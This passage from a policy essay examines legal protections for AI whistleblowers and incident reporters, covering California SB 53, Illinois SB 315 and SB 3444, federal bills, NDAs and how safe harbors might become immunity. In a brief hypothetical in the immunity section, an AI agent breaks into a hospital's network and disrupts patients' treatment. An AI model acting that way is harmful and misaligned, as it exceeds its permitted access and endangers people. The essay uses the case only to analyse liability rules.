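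The Defense Department proposal offers contractors less protection. It promises that someone who reports in good faith will not face "adverse contract action" on the basis of "that report alone". *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* points out that this may be less than contractors hope for. A contracting officer who reads about a failure and then finds a missed deadline could cite both. But the program would accept protected disclosures from soldiers, civilian employees and subcontractors at any level, so the department wouldn't have to rely on a company's managers to come forward.

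### Employees who speak up

These protections for companies don't help an engineer whose managers decide not to report. SB 53 separately bars AI developers from punishing certain employees who disclose what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the law.

Once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order temporary relief during the case, and it must consider whether the dismissal might discourage colleagues from speaking up. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

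These rights are limited to "covered employees", whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A billing software engineer who sees an alarming log probably isn't covered. She would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not of dangers that break no law. Outside contractors may have the same difficulty, although contractors at Cruise were the first to know about the dragging.

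SB 53 also protects disclosures only to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. It doesn't list journalists or outside researchers. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026, said the company had objected to how much he spoke to outside safety organizations. Even if his account is right, the law might not have protected those conversations.

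Illinois will offer somewhat broader protection. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) gives covered employees similar rights and amends the state's general whistleblower law to protect any employee who discloses a violation of the new act in good faith. The amendment doesn't specify whom the employee has to tell.

These state provisions concern developers of frontier AI models, so a robotaxi engineer has different rights. Federal law protects vehicle manufacturers' employees who report safety defects. It also lets the government pay a whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects from the company, if the total is more than $1 million. NHTSA's $1.5 million penalty against Cruise would exceed that threshold. SB 53 offers no reward, though financial regulators have found rewards useful. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold,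 2025) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012.

Bullock and Arnold support a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, that would fill some of the gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in 2025 with bipartisan support, and it will expire with the other federal bills if Congress doesn't pass it. It would protect employees who tell the government or their managers about substantial and specific dangers from AI, even if the company has broken no law. It would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal a model's weights. Speculative fears about the distant future probably wouldn't qualify, and neither would disclosures to the press. Those limits protect trade secrets, but they leave an employee with few options if the authorities ignore her.

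### When the employer no longer exists

A closure weakens most of these rights in practice. The usual remedy for retaliation is to get the job back, which doesn't help if the job no longer exists. A company that dismisses a whole team can also easily show that it would have dismissed the whistleblower anyway. If the company goes bankrupt, she has to claim compensation alongside its other creditors. If it sells the program, the sale contract may leave the seller liable for her claim, and the seller may have little money left.

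The internal reporting channel closes with the program, so an employee who lost her job in the shutdown would have to report to the government. She can no longer be fired for reporting, but she may have signed an agreement that limits what she can say. In May 2024, OpenAI faced a public outcry for pressuring departing employees to sign such agreements or lose equity they had already earned. The terms would have stopped them from criticizing the company, even using public facts. OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce them.

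This kind of contract can do the most damage to an investigation during a closure, because everyone who understands the system leaves at about the same time, and many need severance pay. SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures. Its definition of covered employees doesn't mention former employees, so it could be disputed whether the law protects someone who first comes forward months after a layoff. The federal whistleblower bill would cover former employees and make contracts that waive its rights unenforceable. Bullock and Arnold think courts might refuse to enforce such contracts even without the bill, but someone who can't afford a lawsuit may stay silent anyway.

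When a regulator suspends a program, it could deal with part of this problem by requiring the company, before the first layoffs, to tell every departing employee and contractor in writing that no agreement prevents them from talking to investigators. That would cost almost nothing. The notice wouldn't help people who worry that talking will keep them from being hired elsewhere, because a law against retaliation by one AI company doesn't require another to hire them.

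### When protection turns into immunity

Critics of safe harbors worry that a reckless company could report quickly and then claim that nothing it had reported could be used against it. That risk depends on whether the law protects the report itself or the conduct it describes.

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and disrupts the treatment of several patients. The company sends the Commerce Department a 40-page report with its logs attached. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, patients who sue couldn't use the report. They could still demand the original logs, even though the company attached them to the report, because in lawsuits the bill protects only the report and material created solely to prepare it.

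The bill's restriction on governments is less carefully drafted. It bars them from using "information submitted" in a report to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action, a phrase broader than the report itself. A federal agency might read in the report that managers had ignored three warnings, and then obtain the managers' emails. The company would argue that the agency knew to look for the emails only because of the report. The bill preserves liability provable with information "obtained independently of the report", but it doesn't specify whether emails found this way would count. If a court sided with the company, reporting first could protect it from regulators for everything it had mentioned. Congress could prevent this by stating that records that existed before the report remain usable, however officials learned of them.

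Secrecy could have a similar effect. The bill doesn't require the company to tell the hospital, and the public can't obtain the report. If the hospital never noticed the break-in, its patients would keep their legal rights but wouldn't know they had anyone to sue. A duty to notify victims, like the one in the proposed SAFE exchange, would solve this problem without disclosing the report.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) would have shielded a developer from liability for "critical harms" it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had followed the protocol before releasing the model. The bill defines critical harms as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, when a model helps someone make or use a weapon such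 as a biological one, or acts on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

Under SB 3444, a developer whose agent seriously injured 99 patients through ordinary negligence could be liable to all of them. If the agent injured 100, the bill could protect the developer from every claim, even if the patients had complete logs and could prove the negligence. The bill requires safety documents before an incident but no report afterwards, so the public would give up its claims against the developer without learning anything more about what went wrong.

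A just culture protects workers, but it doesn't usually excuse their employer from compensating the people it hurts. Supporters of SB 3444 could still say the bill resembles a just culture, since it excuses honest mistakes but not recklessness. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology, according to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that fault typically doesn't matter when a company does something highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove in AI cases.

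SB 3444 could even have made employees less candid. If victims could win only by proving recklessness, a written warning that managers had ignored would become the most valuable evidence against the company, and its lawyers would have a strong reason to discourage employees from writing such warnings. Robbie Miller's email to Uber's executives five days before the Tempe crash is an example of such a warning.

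Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and supported a rival bill that required incident reports. OpenAI at first backed SB 3444, which its sponsor had described as an OpenAI initiative. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the bill's liability protection and had merely been silent about it. OpenAI then joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, which grew out of the rival bill.

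The Illinois Senate extended SB 3444's committee deadline several times and sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, the last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) record. Six weeks later the governor signed SB 315, which provides that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law".
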